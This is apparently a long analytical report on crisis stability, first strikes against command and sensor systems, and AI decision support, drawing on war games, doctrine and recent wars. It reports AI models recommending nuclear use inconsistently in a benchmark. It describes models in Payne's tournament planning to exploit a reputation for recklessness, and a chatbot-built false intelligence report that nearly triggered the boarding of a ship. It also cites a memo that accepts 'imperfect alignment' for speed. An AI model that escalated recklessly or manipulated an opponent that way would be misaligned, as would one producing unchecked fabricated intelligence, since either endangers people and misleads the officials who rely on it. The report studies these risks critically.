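Most results did not differ significantly between the two groups. Both mixed diplomacy, economic pressure and military measures in the first round, and their responses were about equally forceful overall. The group that knew about Purple's AI chose mild signals more often, expecting its software to notice them, while the other group more often used moderately forceful moves to test Purple's reactions. Both groups gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation.

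The exception came in the third round, after Purple had struck Green's intelligence satellites, early-warning radars and airfields with conventional weapons. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes, while those who did not know chose a more aggressive but still conventional response, hoping to end the fighting sooner and make up for what they did not know.

In discussion, the two groups also gave different reasons for choosing targets. Players who knew about Purple's AI talked about confusing the software that advised Purple's leaders, partly to slow the crisis down. The other group preferred to destroy weapons because it could not tell what attacking the software would achieve. Some players in that group worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its AI giving advice based on old information. However, the difference in the targets each group chose was not statistically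 significant.

The evidence from CSIS's games is too weak to support its conclusion that AI was as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. Each group had only about 15 players, so the study could easily have missed a large effect. Players also discussed their choices together, so one persuasive player could have influenced several answers. Every group faced a rival with AI, so the games could test only the effect of knowing more or less about the rival's AI.

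The one significant result also needs to be replicated, because the researchers made at least six comparisons between the groups. If AI knowledge made no difference to any of them, and the tests were independent and each had a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive in six tests would be about 26 per cent.

The third round came closer than the other studies to the position of a second mover that has lost its sensors. But the players knew from their briefing who had attacked, what had been hit and that Green had lost 10 per cent of its air and naval forces. Besmar's prime minister, with four radars silent and seven ships not answering, would know none of this for certain. Both groups also suffered the same attack, so the game could not show how the damage affected their decisions.

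Payne's models faced a small version of this problem. When an accident made an action more severe, only the side responsible knew it was an accident, and the opponent saw a deliberate escalation. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and models that had caused one sometimes planned to exploit the resulting reputation for recklessness. Although neither side knew the other's intentions, both could see every action, and their sensors never failed.

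### Asking the same question again

A single game can mislead if the player might have chosen differently on another day. People are hard to retest because they remember the first game, but language models are easier. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, 76 of which concern escalation in a crisis. The scenarios vary which country is seeking advice. Eight models answered every question five times, with the possible answers in random order, giving about 380,000 responses.

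In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, or threatening or using conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that chose one of the two nuclear options ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE 4.5 to 23 per cent for GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

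GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in this benchmark and in Payne's tournament. The tournament gave it more chances to use nuclear weapons, since the average deadline game lasted 11 turns. But at a rate of 2 per cent per turn, only about one game in five would have included nuclear use, whereas all eight of its deadline games did. The rules and the story therefore seem to matter a great deal, and neither result gives a general rate at which GPT-5.2 would recommend nuclear war.

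The models' answers also varied when the same question was repeated. Over five runs, a model gave the same answer every time on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek-V3.2 did this on 42 per cent. If Besmar's staff put such a question to one of these models only once, they could not know whether it would give the opposite advice if asked again.

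Changing which country was asking had a larger effect than adding alarming sentences. Across all models, nuclear options made up 31 per cent of the answers when North Korea was asking and about 10 per cent when the United States was. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this difference may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines. Adding that the state's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was possible raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM, but made no significant difference to the other five models. Jensen and colleagues also cite an experiment by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

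This instability weakens conclusions from Payne's tournament, where a given pair of models rarely met twice in the same scenario. Gemini's decision to start a nuclear war on turn four might be its usual response to that prompt, or it might occur in only one game in ten. Repeating the game a hundred times would show which, at little cost.

The benchmark gives the model no option to ask for more information. This matters especially for a second mover like Besmar, whose best choice may be to check whether an alarm is real. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers. The benchmark also has no human answers for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a war game between the United States and China that had no nuclear options. As Jensen and colleagues summarise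 it, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed.

These scores will date quickly. By October 2026, newer models had superseded all three in Payne's tournament and at least six of the eight in the benchmark: Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GLM-4.7, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. The newer models might be steadier or more cautious, or might react to deadlines differently, but researchers would still need to repeat questions and vary their wording.

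### Players who go home afterwards

The people in these games knew that nobody would die. The players in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* still seem to have taken it seriously. One who played the head of state reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons. When the researchers checked people's understanding of the scenario, 97.5 per cent of players in an online session answered correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read it as a survey. However, players who understood the scenario may not have felt the fear they would in a real crisis.

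Invented stakes could bias the results in either direction. Players might try something reckless because they will never see the consequences, or avoid it because colleagues are watching. In the second crisis, about nine teams in ten did not use nuclear weapons, but real cabinets might not show the same restraint. Differences between groups are more reliable, since every team knew it was playing a game. But even these differences could be misleading if players are especially keen to try a clever new weapon when the stakes aren't real.

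Who plays may also affect the results. Of the 580 players, 71 per cent were American and 73 per cent were men. More than half had at least 15 years' professional experience, though players in the online sessions ranged from students to a former head of state. Only 16 per cent said they were nuclear experts. Some came because advertisements mentioned new technology and crisis stability, so they may have been more interested in cyberweapons than an ordinary cabinet would be. The CSIS players were more uniformly experienced, but there were far fewer of them, and the CSIS researchers wanted more players from outside the United States.

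### The experiment still to run

None of the four studies varied how much a side would gain by striking first in a conventional war, randomly took away players' information, or gave people AI decision support and then fed it bad data. Dougherty's war games, in which Chinese and Russian teams attacked American networks, did disrupt players' communications, but they explored how a force might cope and were not a controlled comparison.

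A better test would have two teams play Arland and Besmar against each other in separate rooms, with no nuclear weapons. An opening attack would knock out one of the other side's radars in half of the games and blind its whole fleet in the rest. Both teams would know which kind of game they were playing. At regular intervals, each team would write down how likely it thought the other was to attack, then decide whether to strike, wait or take a precaution such as sending its ships to sea. Researchers could compare the F/S threshold with the estimates at which teams chose to strike.

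The central claim, that vulnerable command makes peaceful states more dangerous, would gain support if teams struck on weaker suspicion when an attack could blind the fleet. If they mostly sent their ships to sea, that would strengthen the objection that frightened states have safer choices. The written estimates would also show whether one team's precautions made the other more afraid.

A second stage would begin after an attack. Some of the attacked teams would keep a working display, some would lose it and some would see false information. Half of each group would have AI decision support trained on intact data. Researchers could then measure how long teams took to notice the problem, whether they identified the right attacker and which targets they chose to hit in return.

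An experiment to test whether a larger first-strike advantage makes teams more likely to attack would need many participants. If 10 per cent of teams attack when striking first gains little, researchers would need about 60 teams in each condition for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 30 per cent. Comparing small and large advantages, with and without AI support, would take 240 teams, or about 1,200 people if each team had five. That is twice as many people as Schneider and her colleagues recruited over two years, and it covers only the first stage of the experiment. Researchers could first run thousands of trial games with language models to find flaws in the rules, but the results could not replace evidence of how a frightened cabinet would decide.

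## Do states plan such attacks, and what happened when they made them?

The United States, China and Russia all publish some of their thinking on how to open a war. Their officers write freely about blinding an opponent early. They say less about whether to do so before the opponent has attacked, and the strongest claims about that often come from foreign analysts, who infer what the texts don't state.

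### Official policy and analysts' readings

China's stated policy is to strike second. Its 2019 defence white paper repeats that China will attack only if attacked, and since 1964 China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese military textbooks are less restrictive. *The Science of Military Strategy*, by scholars at China's Academy of Military Science (English edition, 2005), distinguishes the first shot in politics from the first shot in battle. If another country has already violated China's sovereignty, Chinese forces could fire first and still regard themselves as responding. A government in Besmar that reasoned this way about Arland's patrols could fire the first shots in the strait without believing it had started the war.

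Jeffrey Engstrom of RAND read a large body of Chinese military writing for *Systems Confrontation and System Destruction Warfare* (2018). In his account, Chinese officers see war as a contest between whole systems. They want to attack the enemy's flow of information, essential parts such as headquarters and sensors, the structure that connects those parts, and the tempo of the whole system. According to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), the Pentagon thinks this is probably the main theory behind China's way of war. A newer Chinese concept, multi-domain precision warfare, would use AI to find the weak points. The theory doesn't settle whether China would strike first, because a country that had just been attacked would also want to paralyse its attacker.

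The Bush administration made preemptive and preventive war official US doctrine in 2002 and repeated it in 2006 (Lindley 2006, *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*). The Pentagon's dictionary, however, reserved "preemptive" for attacks based on "incontrovertible evidence that an enemy attack is imminent". Arland's threshold of 50 per cent would fall far short of that standard.

In the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US Defense Department now calls itself, Pete Hegseth tells the armed forces that "speed wins", but he mostly means the speed of buying and installing software. His memo of 9 January says the newest commercial models should reach military users within 30 days of public release. A monthly board can waive any requirement not set by law, and the memo lists testing and certification among the areas where officials should remove obstacles. It also says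 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system does what its makers and users intend.

One of the memo's seven leading projects would build AI agents for everything from planning a campaign to carrying out individual strikes. Another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The public text does not mention striking first, but the memo also has a classified annex. The memo could affect a crisis indirectly, because an opponent who reads it learns that American forces want to act faster and will accept more software errors to do so. That opponent may then think a mistaken American attack is more likely.

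Russian generals have spoken more openly about acting early. In a speech in March 2019, Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff, described a "strategy of active defence". He said Russia should get ahead of an opponent, find its vulnerable points and threaten them with unacceptable damage. In *Russian Military Strategy* (2021), Michael Kofman and colleagues at CNA, an American research organisation, interpret the concept as including disorganising an enemy's command in the first phase of a war and taking preemptive measures against an imminent threat. Their interpretation is based on speeches and journals, and Russia's war plans are secret.

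Russia's official nuclear policy, last revised in November 2024, is more specific. It allows nuclear use in response to a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on critical state or military sites if the attack would disrupt Russia's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. This is the danger Acton and colleagues saw in entanglement, written into official policy. The 2020 version had the same condition.

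Russia has not always acted on it. Ukrainian drones damaged an early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed strategic bombers on their airfields in June 2025, but Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Moscow had little reason to think a nuclear strike would follow. It might have interpreted the same damage very differently if American drones had caused it.

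### Nine thousand requests

Procurement notices are a better guide than doctrine to what an army is trying to obtain. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, collected more than 9,000 AI-related notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. They used a language model to identify and translate the notices, then reviewed a large subset by hand.

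Many of the requests would suit an attack on an opponent's sensors and communications links. The military asked for tools to detect and interfere with satellite communications, a library of jamming algorithms, and software to work out a satellite's orbit precisely enough to track it. Other requests were for tools to find submarines from sonar recordings or to follow ships by combining data from several sensors. One was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

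Other requests would help a force that had been hit. Chinese buyers wanted battlefield networks that do not depend on a central point, algorithms to overcome an enemy's jamming, and software to detect intruders, trace them and lure them towards false targets. They also wanted tools to recognise deepfakes. A military preparing only to strike first would have less use for these.

Probasco and colleagues did not count the requests by purpose, because many were too vague or served several purposes, so the collection cannot show whether China is spending more on breaking networks or on protecting its own. In the notices about space, the Chinese word for "target" can mean any object that a sensor is observing. Most contracts were small and short, often lasting three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The notices exclude classified purchases and do not show whether any product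 worked or entered service.

Some of the software that China's military requested could affect a crisis even if nobody planned an attack. It would monitor news and social media around the world, predict political events and help commanders plan a response. Many armed forces want decision support, but Probasco and colleagues think Chinese leaders want it partly because they distrust their own officers' judgement, and warn that the United States may have to rethink how it sends signals to Beijing. In the strait, Arland's president might give a speech meant to calm Besmar, only for a program to flag it as a sign of invasion because it had learned to associate such speeches with invasions.

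### Three wars out of 67

Preemptive wars have been rare, though they should be fairly common if a first-strike advantage is as dangerous as the models suggest. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted a war as preemptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker expected to be attacked soon. Only three of the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 met this definition: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and Israel's attack on its neighbours in 1967.

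Lindley's figure is much higher. He classed 29 per cent of 79 major wars between 1816 and 1997, about 23 wars, as preemptive or preventive. The difference comes mostly from his definition, which counted wars in which a state content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. His databases do not record how soon the attacker expected trouble, so he could not separate preemptive wars from preventive ones. Together with Reiter's count, his results suggest that nearly all of those wars were preventive.

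Lindley also found that the states starting these wars had less than half the combined power of the states they attacked, which he took as a sign of desperation. States that attacked to change the existing order usually had at least twice their victims' power. In earlier work on the same wars, he and a student found that the states that started wars won 73 per cent of them in the nineteenth century but only 33 per cent after 1945.

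Reiter's count is evidence against the view that fear of going second often causes war by itself, but it is weaker evidence that the fear is harmless. For example, fear of a surprise attack might have dominated only 20 crises in those 165 years, with leaders finding a way out of 17. The three wars that resulted, including the First World War, would be less than 5 per cent of all wars, but each of the 20 crises would have had a 15 per cent chance of ending in war.

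Leaders may also avoid preemptive wars because they see the danger. Reiter took up the subject again in *Untied Hands* (2025). According to a note on the book from PRIO, the peace research institute in Oslo, he holds that leaders tend to be careful and that the historical record shows essentially no wars from inadvertent escalation. That record is a poorer guide if an opening attack removes the time and information leaders need to decide carefully, or if governments give up that time to react faster.

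Fearon argued that a first-strike advantage can also contribute to wars that it does not cause by itself, and Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War* repeats the point. Reiter's method would attribute such a war to whatever dispute the two sides failed to settle.

### Egypt's air force on the ground

Israel's attack on 5 June 1967 is the usual example of a preemptive war. Egypt had moved its army into the Sinai desert, sent away UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. Israel had called up its reserves, which took so many workers out of the economy that each week of waiting was expensive. In the simple model, the expense of waiting lowers the threshold for attack.

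It remains disputed how certain an Egyptian attack was. American intelligence did not think one was imminent and expected Israel to win whoever struck first. Menachem Begin, a minister in the Israeli cabinet at the time, said in 1982 that Egypt's troops in the Sinai had not proved it was about to attack. So even in this case, Israel acted partly from fear of an immediate attack and partly from other motives, including the wish to reopen the straits.

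Israeli pilots waited to attack until Egypt's dawn patrols had landed. They destroyed some 300 Egyptian aircraft that day, most of them on the ground, and lost 19 of their own. Wohlstetter had worried about exposed American bombers, but his reasoning fits Egypt's airfields almost perfectly.

The Egyptian command system, by contrast, failed largely on its own. A Jordanian radar station detected the Israeli aircraft and sent the agreed code word, but the warning never reached the airfields. Anti-aircraft crews had orders to hold their fire because Field Marshal Amer, the head of the armed forces, was flying to the Sinai that morning. Amer then told the Jordanians that Egypt had destroyed three-quarters of the attacking planes, and Jordan joined a war that Egypt was already losing. The next day he ordered a hasty retreat from the Sinai, which became a rout.

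Egypt's army was still large when he gave that order. Its collapse supports the claim that the side that acts second can make bad decisions even while much of its force is intact. But the false reports came from Egypt's own officers, who were afraid to pass on bad news, so better radars would not have prevented them.

### An hour before the invasion

Attackers nearly always call their wars defensive. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, says they always describe their attacks as preventive or preemptive. Vladimir Putin claimed self-defence when he invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but Ukraine was not about to attack Russia, and Russian troops had been gathering on the border for months.

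About an hour before the invasion, intruders disabled satellite internet across Ukraine and parts of Europe. They used a badly configured remote-access system to enter the management network of a satellite operated by Viasat, an American company. They then sent commands that overwrote the memory of tens of thousands of customers' modems, though the satellite kept working. About 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring, and Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems. The United States, Britain and the European Union later blamed Russia.

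The attack worked technically and was well timed, which makes it one of the best examples of a cyberattack used to open a war. Its military value is much less clear. Victor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first spoke of a huge loss of communications, but months later he explained that the army had relied mainly on landlines and kept the satellite service as a backup. Ukraine's forces held Kyiv. A Russian planner could have known that the modems had failed without knowing how little the army depended on them.

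There is no reliable report that AI had any part in the attack. The attackers used an ordinary method. They found one weak entrance, reached the controls and used a centralised management system to send a legitimate command to every modem at once.

### Eighteen hours in June 2025

When Israel bombed Iran on 13 June 2025, its government called the attack preemptive, but Benjamin Netanyahu's main argument was for a preventive strike: Iran could produce a nuclear weapon within months or perhaps a year. American intelligence had assessed that spring that Iran was not building a weapon, and the United States and Iran were due to hold another round of nuclear talks two days after the attack.

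Israel's first strikes killed the chief of Iran's armed forces, the head of the Revolutionary Guards and the commander of their missile force. Agents inside Iran used smuggled drones to hit air defences and missile launchers. Israeli officials told the Associated Press that AI had helped intelligence officers sift large amounts of data to choose targets, but did not say how many targets the software had found or how often it was wrong. People had also spent years recruiting agents and smuggling in the drones.

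Iran sent about 100 drones towards Israel that morning but did not launch its first large missile attack until the evening, about 18 hours after the bombing began. The delay probably helped Israel a good deal, because Israeli aircraft used the time to hunt launchers. Iran then replaced its dead commanders and kept firing. Over 12 days it launched roughly 550 ballistic missiles and 1,000 drones. Israel and its allies stopped the great majority, and those that got through killed about 30 people.

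Measured the same way as the earlier examples, the attack on Iran's command system gained Israel most of a day. Iran still retaliated and did not surrender, and it then had eight months to prepare for a second Israeli attempt.

### Iran after its leaders were dead

The United States and Israel made the second attempt together on 28 February 2026. The American case for it was partly preemptive. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, told reporters that the United States knew Israel would attack, expected Iran to respond against American forces, and wanted to strike first to reduce casualties. But the Iranian attack he described would have been a response to Israel's attack, and the United States might have tried to stop Israel. Reuters reported that Pentagon officials had told congressional staff they had no intelligence of an Iranian plan to strike first. Donald Trump's other aims, ending Iran's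 nuclear programme and destroying its missiles, were preventive.

The opening strikes on Iran killed Ali Khamenei, supreme leader since 1989, along with the defence minister, the chief of staff and the head of the Revolutionary Guards. General Dan Caine, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that cyber and space forces had moved first, to stop Iran from seeing, communicating and responding. American forces reported hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

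Iran nevertheless began firing missiles within hours, far sooner than in 2025. It aimed at Israel, and at American bases and other sites in several Gulf states. The defence ministry of the United Arab Emirates, one of those states, published running totals that show how much was fired at the country each day.

| Detected by the UAE | 28 February | 1 March | 2 March | 3 March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
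| Ballistic missiles | 137 | 28 | 9 | 12 |
| Drones | 209 | 332 | 148 | 123 |

Missile fire fell by more than 90 per cent in three days. Drone fire rose on the second day and was still more than half its original level on the fourth. Aircraft can find and destroy the large launchers that ballistic missiles need, but a small crew can launch a drone from a simple rack. Drones also did more of the damage. By 3 March the ministry had counted 186 missiles, of which one landed on the country's territory, and 812 drones, of which 57 did.

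These totals come from a single target country, and a government under attack has reasons to overstate how well its defences worked, but the American figures are consistent with them. Caine said on 4 March that Iran's missile launches across the region had fallen by 86 per cent from the first day, and its drone launches by 73 per cent. Some of that decline may have been deliberate, since a government expecting a long war would save its remaining missiles.

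Abbas Araghchi, Iran's foreign minister, gave one explanation for the quick start when he told Al Jazeera on 1 March that military units were somewhat isolated and were acting on general instructions they had received in advance. The Revolutionary Guards had reorganised themselves into provincial commands in 2008, partly so that they could go on fighting without Tehran. This is pre-delegation with conventional weapons, and it worked in the narrow sense that launches continued after the leaders were killed.

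It also had a drawback. Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman, which had been mediating between Tehran and Washington. Araghchi said this had not been Iran's choice. He had reason to disown an embarrassing attack, so his word does not settle whether a local unit acted alone. But a commander working from old instructions could easily make such a mistake.

Iran's drones and missiles mostly hit fixed targets such as airports, ports, bases and the Amazon data centres, as might be expected of a force that cannot find ships or aircraft. Some of these targets were valuable sensors, so the second mover had begun to reduce what the first striker could detect. Satellite images published in the first week showed damage to a large early-warning radar in Qatar and to the radar of an American missile-defence battery in Jordan.

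Both sides were confused. A drone hit an American operations centre at a port in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. On the night of 1 March, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15 fighters by mistake, though all the crew survived. The strain of a drone attack was apparently enough to cause this mistake, even though Kuwait's air defence crews had working radars and allied support and had not lost their leaders.

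Iran's most effective reply, threatening and attacking merchant ships, needed little information. It reduced traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil, to a small fraction of its usual level. Khamenei's son Mojtaba succeeded him in March, and the government was still in place when a ceasefire began in early April. Iran had lost much of its navy, air defence and missile force by then. Its response was poor at winning battles but rather effective at harming its attackers.

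### What AI did in the bombing of Iran

AI had a larger reported role in this campaign than in the others. The Washington Post reported in March that the Maven Smart System, the American military's main targeting software, had used Anthropic's Claude to suggest hundreds of targets, give their coordinates and rank them by importance. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded American forces in the region, confirmed that those forces were using AI tools to sort through data in seconds, and said that people made the final decisions on what to hit.

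That is good evidence that AI helped to prepare a very fast opening attack. It does not show how many of those first 1,000 targets the planners would have hit without AI. They had been studying Iran for decades, had fought a short war there the previous June, and had weeks to make their lists. There is also no comparable account of AI helping Iran to recover, so we cannot use the campaign to judge whether AI favours the first mover or the second.

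Fast targeting also depends on data collected earlier, which may be out of date. On the first day, a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed more than 160 people, according to Iranian authorities. The New York Times reported that a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated target data. The reports did not establish that AI had selected the school, but they show why final human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approving the strike relies on the same outdated record as the software.

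### The Chinese ship

Another error that spring could have widened the war. CNN reported on 18 September 2026 that American forces had prepared to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. An analyst had prepared the report with the help of an AI chatbot. CNN relied on four anonymous sources, according to the Straits Times article *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

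According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, the analyst first asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest from the American special operations command in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel had a plan to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air.

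That second step may have mattered as much as the first, because an officer has less reason to ask where a properly formatted report came from than where a chatbot's answer did. Shanahan had warned that a conclusion could reach senior leaders after everyone had forgotten that AI helped produce it. Experts quoted by CNN said that American agencies use different tools under different rules, with no common standard for checking their output.

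Officials called the operation off once they found the mistake. One of CNN's sources said the report was "entirely false" but had "almost started a war", as quoted in NDTV's *How A Faulty AI Report "Almost Started A War" Between US, China*. The claim about almost starting a war is one person's judgement. Boarding a merchant ship is a serious act, but China could have responded without going to war, by protesting, demanding compensation or detaining an American ship. CNN did not establish what the ship was really carrying, where it was going, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or a government product. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

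The mistake resembles the earlier false alarms, except that officials had time to check, because a cargo ship travels at perhaps 15 knots. Fear of losing a capability played no part, since nobody thought China was about to blind American forces.

The mistake came a few months after the January memo ordered the military to give three million people access to AI models, but none of the accounts connects it to the memo.

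### When the two sides are not equals

Iran could not have mounted a similar attack on the United States, because its missiles could not reach American cities. After the losses of 2025, its air defences could do little to protect its own cities, so American and Israeli aircraft could return every night until they had found the targets they missed. Arland would not have that time against Besmar, because Besmar's surviving ships could sink Arland's fleet on the first afternoon.

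An opening attack would probably disable less of an equal opponent's forces than the attacks on Iran did, and that opponent could probably hit back harder. The Iranian cases are still useful evidence for the first half of the argument, because the attackers did not stop retaliation even under nearly ideal conditions, with complete control of the air and the enemy's leaders dead. A planner who promises that an equal opponent such as Besmar will not respond for two days should have to explain why it would do worse than Iran.

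They are much weaker evidence on whether mutual fear leads peaceful states to attack. The United States and Israel struck for reasons other than expecting Iran to blind them. Iran had been bombed eight months earlier, and in February 2026 it watched two American aircraft carriers and many more aircraft gather nearby. It had good reason to expect an attack, but it waited. The threshold rule can explain why without assuming that Iran felt safe. An Iranian first strike could not have disabled American forces, so F would have been nearly as large as S, and attacking would also have ended the talks still under way through Oman.

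Egypt and Israel in 1967 were closer to the symmetrical case, because each could destroy the other's air force on the ground. This is also the only one of the four cases in which fear of an imminent attack was an important motive. That is what the theory would predict, but a single war is weak support for it.

A more recent comparison is the four-day war in May 2025 between India and Pakistan, which could each do the other great harm. It followed a terrorist attack in Kashmir. India struck air-defence radars and then several airbases, including one in Rawalpindi close to the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan replied with missiles and drones, and the two agreed a ceasefire the same day. Both stopped well short of an all-out attempt to disable the other's command system. Their nuclear weapons may be the reason. If so, the war is a poor guide to a crisis between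 Arland and Besmar, which have none.

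## What would make waiting safer?

A government can make waiting safer by limiting what it would lose if its opponent struck first, which usually limits the opponent's gain too. It can also give both sides less reason to expect an attack, or find more time to check an alarm. A measure that helps in one of these ways may do harm in another. For example, a spare headquarters would limit Besmar's losses, but if Besmar opened it during a crisis, Arland might think an attack was coming.

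### Spare links and paper charts

Suppose each country can blind the other, so F is 40, S is 160, and either will attack if it is more than 25 per cent sure that the other will. Besmar then buys spare satellites, radio links and mobile command posts. If Arland attacks first, Besmar now loses 100 instead of 160, and its stronger reply raises Arland's loss from 40 to 60. Besmar's threshold rises to 40 per cent and Arland's to 37.5 per cent. Besmar's spending alone makes both governments need more evidence before they attack.

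| Measure | What it mainly changes | Cost or drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Spare satellites and links | Loss from being struck, and the attacker's gain | Expensive, with more equipment to protect from intruders |
| Dispersed command posts | Loss from being struck, and the attacker's gain | More people can send a mistaken order |
| Computers with front-line units | Loss from being struck, and the attacker's gain | Perhaps $5 million per site, and the enemy may capture one |
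| Practised fallback procedures | Loss from being struck, and the attacker's gain | Training time, and drills that may alarm the opponent |
| Separate nuclear and conventional systems | Belief that a nuclear attack has begun | Two sets of equipment, and a clearer nuclear target |
| Better warning | Time to decide, and belief that an attack is coming | Leaders may trust it too much |

In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider compares two ways to protect the centres that process warnings and issue orders. Building several centres that can replace each other is safer but more expensive. Strengthening the existing ones against intruders costs less, but nobody can prove in advance that the defenders will keep attackers out. Besmar cannot count its undiscovered software flaws the way it can count its spare satellites.

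Waiting is also safer if Besmar's missiles use different kinds of guidance, because Arland then needs more than one method to stop them all. Jamming satellite signals can send a satellite-guided missile off course, but not one that steers with its own instruments, although the second kind may be less accurate.

Local computing would let Besmar's ten ships keep sharing targets after losing the coastal data centre. Kaluderovic estimated $5 million per installation for front-line servers, so equipping all ten ships would cost about $50 million. The software would also need regular updates, or the ships might run different versions and identify the same object differently.

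Fallback procedures are probably the best value. Besmar's captains could spend one day a month working with paper charts and signal lamps, and its headquarters could sometimes go silent without warning to see how the captains respond. Ukraine's army coped without Viasat's modems in 2022 largely because it had landlines. A fallback is much less useful if the captains have to learn it under fire.

Separating nuclear from conventional systems is harder to pay for. Schneider observes that as equipment becomes more expensive, governments struggle to justify buying any that has only a nuclear role. A warning satellite that also helps intercept conventional missiles is easier to justify because it is useful every day, even if there is never a nuclear war.

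### Better warning, more mistakes

AI could give leaders time by ruling out false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is probably a missile. Other programs might compare a launch's infrared signature with those of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor.

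Agahi points out that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, which depends on political and military context that the software may lack. In 1995, for instance, Russian radars correctly detected a rocket launched from Norway, but it was carrying scientific instruments.

Fewer false alarms can also lead to more mistaken attacks. In the earlier example, an alarm from Besmar's sensors meant a 32 per cent chance of attack, so a government that strikes only when the chance is above 40 per cent would wait. If new software halves the false alarms, the chance rises to 49 per cent after each alarm, and the same government strikes. Over 1,000 nights it would attack by mistake about 47 times, whereas with the old sensors it would never have attacked.

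With a threshold of 50 per cent, the government would wait in both cases. Better warning is therefore safest for a government that has also made its forces harder to cripple.

### Resilience, efficiency and control

Schneider argues that a network can seldom be resilient, efficient and tightly controlled at once. The dense networks that survive damage best make it hard to keep orders private and under control. Blockchains, shared records that many computers keep and check, are widely spread and controlled but often slow. A state could try to build a network with all three qualities, but it would be complicated and often expensive.

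Suppose Arland has a 70 per cent chance of destroying any command post it attacks, and each of Besmar's posts has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of mistakenly ordering the fleet to fire.

| Who can order the fleet to fire | Chance that enough posts survive to give the order | Chance of a mistaken order in a ten-day crisis |
|---|---|---|
| One headquarters | 30% | 1% |
| Any one of ten posts | 97% | 10% |
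| Any two of ten posts together | 85% | 0.05% |

Spreading authority over ten posts makes an order much more likely to survive the attack, but it also makes a mistaken order ten times as likely. Requiring two posts to agree nearly eliminates these mistakes if the posts make them independently. If all ten see the same false radar picture, two posts will order an attack almost as readily as one. The posts also need a working link and time to confer, which Arland will try to deny them.

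Nuclear forces face a similar conflict between guarding weapons and being able to use them. In *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*, Futter (2016) distinguishes two kinds of intruder. Those who want to stop a weapon from working are probably states, while those who want to cause a launch are more likely to be terrorists or other groups. Extra locks and checks help against the second kind but can make a weapon slower to use. Futter thought the United States, Russia and to a lesser extent China were more worried about being unable to launch, and were leaving themselves more open to outsiders as a result.

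### When nobody answers the radio

A state can also decide in advance what its forces should do if they lose contact with their leaders.

| Arrangement | Who acts | What the attacker can no longer count on | Worst mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion in a conventional war | Local commanders, within standing orders | Forces that sit idle waiting for orders | Hitting a neutral country, or fighting on after a ceasefire |
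| Nuclear pre-delegation | Officers with advance authority | Preventing retaliation by killing or isolating the leaders | An officer starts a nuclear war over a broken link |
| Automated retaliation | Software, sometimes with a person making the last decision | Officers who hesitate or are dead | A faulty sensor or program starts a nuclear war |

In a conventional war, leaders can limit the harm by writing narrow orders. Besmar's prime minister might allow captains who have heard nothing for two hours to fire on Arland's warships inside the strait, but not on ports or merchant ships. Such limits might have prevented the Iranian drone strike on Duqm, if a local unit did launch it on its own. The orders should also expire, perhaps after a day, because a captain out of contact will not hear about a ceasefire.

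Delegating authority to use nuclear weapons in advance follows the same reasoning, but one mistake could kill millions. President Eisenhower gave some American commanders this authority in the late 1950s, and some teams in Schneider and colleagues' war game planned to delegate it once they learned that their command system was vulnerable. Schneider warns that fear of a cyberattack could lead a state to put its forces on alert and pre-delegate authority, after which even a minor intrusion might confuse a crew into launching.

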